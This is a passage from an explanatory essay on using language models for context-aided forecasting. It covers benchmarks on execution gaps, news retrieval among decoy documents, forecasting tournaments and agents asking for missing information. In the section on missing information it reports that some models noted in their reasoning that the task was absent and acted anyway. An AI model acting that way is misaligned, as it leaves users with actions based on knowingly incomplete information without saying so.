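The language models in that study are now old. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same benchmark. They asked each model to explain how the text should affect the forecast before giving any numbers. Three language models then compared each explanation with a correct one the researchers had written. These three agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time.

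Models often explained the effect correctly and then failed to apply it, which Ashok and colleagues call the *execution gap*. It was most common in small models but persisted in the largest. The gap's size depends partly on the threshold used. A model counted as applying its explanation only if the text cut its error by at least half in the period concerned, so a 40% cut would count as a failure. The researchers therefore also report results for thresholds from 30% to 80%.

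In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the need to understand any event. They took 10,000 stretches of real data that the best numerical programs forecast poorly. For each, they converted what had actually happened into a short structured description. For the bread shop, the description might be "temporary fall, from day 1 to day 2", followed by the size of the fall. This is close to an event term with every value filled in correctly.

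With these descriptions, the error of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 40.7% and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 29.6%. Claude still only matched the best program that used past numbers alone, even though Claude had information about the future. The test measures sizes on a scale from 0, the lowest past value, to 100, the highest. If the shop's sales had ranged from 70 to 130 loaves, five points on this scale would be three loaves. GPT-5.6 Sol matched every stated size to within five points in 82% of cases, and Claude did so in 41%.

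These forecasts ran from 30 to 900 steps, and both models did much better on the shorter ones, so a shop that needs one number for tomorrow has an easier task. Both models also handled some changes far better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by about two thirds when the description included a lasting change of level, like the one a new supermarket causes, but by only 6% when it included a change in a repeating pattern, such as busier Saturdays.

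The best results came from dividing the work between a numerical program and a language model. In MoiraiAgent, the numerical program makes an ordinary forecast, and the language model then writes code to change it and checks the result. The system matched every stated size in 93% of cases. Ashok and colleagues found that asking a language model to correct an existing forecast, instead of making one from scratch, reduced errors by up to 50%. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) describes another arrangement. The leading numerical forecasters take only numbers, so a language model processes the text and supplies the result as additional input variables. The shop's forecaster would again need a storm variable, which the language model would fill in.

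### Judging the size of the storm

In the shop, nobody knows in advance that the storm will reduce sales by 60 loaves. A language model has learned that storms generally keep people indoors, which lowers sales. It may also have learned that people stock up on bread beforehand, which raises them. The net effect depends on the street, the day of the week and how many customers come by car.

When Ashok and colleagues added solved examples of similar tasks to the models' prompts, errors fell by more than 25% even for the largest models. The shop could likewise include its sales from earlier storms. If it has no such records, the model has to guess, and people who adjust forecasts also guess badly.

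Training a model on many such cases would require number series with matching text, which few businesses keep. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to create them. A language model is given an old series, including how it continued, and writes a passage that somebody could plausibly have had before the continuation happened. The researchers keep the passage only if it improves a forecast. This produces plenty of examples, but all of them contain useful text, while much of what a shopkeeper types may be irrelevant to bread sales.

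### Finding the storm in the news

The shopkeeper might not have to type anything if the software could search for news of the storm. Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, tested this by hiding the useful text among 10,342 documents, about two thirds of which were decoys. For the bread shop, a decoy might be an article about last month's storm, a storm in another town, or the effect of tomorrow's storm on train times. A search program had to find the relevant facts for each of 279 tasks and pass a summary to a forecasting program.

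Four of the five search programs recovered less than 5% of the relevant facts. The best, OpenAI's Codex, recovered 27.9%. On the expert-written tasks, Codex found 26% of the facts about the past but only 16% of those about the future, which include the storm warnings. Bad searches also made forecasts worse. A forecaster based on Google's Gemini had an error of 0.341 with no text, 0.253 with the right text, 0.336 with Codex's summary and 0.649 with the summary from the worst program.

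Tang and colleagues believe real searches would probably go worse, since their documents contain none of the conflicting sources found on the web. But they designed the decoys to push forecasts in the wrong direction, and local newspaper articles aren't written to do that. A bread shop could also avoid most of the search by subscribing to one weather service, but that would cover only the weather.

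Real news seems to help when a system gets the right articles. *LEAF* (2026) reports that adding relevant events improved the forecasts of 16 language models across several fields. It also warns that older tests can mislead. Results on market forecasts looked 147% better when the researchers used outdated data, probably because the models had already learned what happened next.

A contest about future events avoids this problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth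 for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

Seven months earlier, Metaculus (2026), the company that runs the contest, had written that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. The cup doesn't show whether AI has passed them, because its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. It also cites stronger evidence from July, when the Forecasting Research Institute found the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a separate test.

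The scoring also rewards anyone who can watch the news constantly, which these systems do well. For one question, a system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. The same ability would be useful to a company with suppliers in many countries.

Reading the news is less useful to the bread shop, because no newspaper will report tonight that a water main has burst outside its door. Tournament organisers also write questions that specify which event matters and what to estimate. One asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship. The shop's software is asked only how many loaves to order. This difference may shrink. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can also write their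 own questions about the future.

The shop also needs to answer a conditional question, which is how far demand will fall if a storm comes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best people, and were preparing a new test. A system might therefore be excellent at predicting whether the storm will arrive but only mediocre at predicting its effect on bread sales.

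### Noticing that something is missing

If the burst main isn't in the news, the system can still ask the shopkeeper. A language model has more reason to ask than the shop's old software did, because it can assign some probability to storms, strikes and burst pipes.

Models don't always ask for missing information, even when they can. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports a test in which three models each worked through 100 office tasks. Each task lacked a necessary piece of information, and the models had a way to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time the order in the shop example might already have gone out.

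A model can sometimes fill in missing information by itself, so asking more questions doesn't always help. *LHAW* (2026) measured how much asking helped on programming tasks with information removed, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The option to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points, to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 79% success rate without the option and gained nothing from it. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of attempts but gained more from each question than any other model.

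A model can also identify missing information in its reasoning and still act without it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the entire task description with a meaningless placeholder and collected 4,000 responses from each model across three simulated environments, including an online shop. Each response could be either an action or a question. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the task was missing and then acted anyway, which resembles the execution gap in forecasting.

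These results may date quickly, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. They may also depend on the software around the model, which selects the model's input and carries out its actions. *AM-Bench* (2026) therefore tests 48 tasks with different combinations of models and surrounding software.

The shop's problem is harder than any of these tests in one respect: nothing is visibly missing, as it is when a file is absent or an instruction is unreadable. "Order bread for tomorrow" is a complete instruction and the sales figures are all there, so a model that asks only when something looks incomplete will never ask about the storm. A designer would still have to make it ask on a schedule, as with the old software.

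### Events that nobody has a word for

Suppose customers start looking at the shelves and leaving without buying anything, and the shopkeeper doesn't know why. The event has no name, but she can describe it to a language model, which can then lower the order. Liu and colleagues gave their models descriptions of only the timing, shape and size of each change, without any causes, and the forecasts still improved.

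Without information about the cause, though, the model can't predict how long the change will last, so its best option is to order somewhat less, keep its uncertainty high and check again the next day.

A made-up name would help if the event happened again. The shopkeeper could call it "the browsing" and explain the term in a sentence. If the system stored that label beside the sales figures each time, it could estimate the effect of the browsing just as it does for storms. But a language model that starts every evening with only the latest message would have no record of the label or its meaning.

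Sometimes people can describe everything involved in a problem but don't know how the things are connected. In Panama, fever-carrying mosquitoes bred in bowls of water that doctors had put out. The doctors wouldn't have mentioned the bowls in a report on the fever, because they didn't think the bowls mattered. A language model trained on the medical books of the time would have been unlikely to ask about them.

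A system that reads ordinary language might have suggested the connection between the bowls and the fever by itself. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that its author used to doubt that language models could produce ideas near the limits of human knowledge, and changed his mind after they solved important open problems in mathematics. But a mathematician can check a proof on paper, whereas testing the connection in Panama would have meant taking the bowls away from some of the beds and counting the cases of fever.
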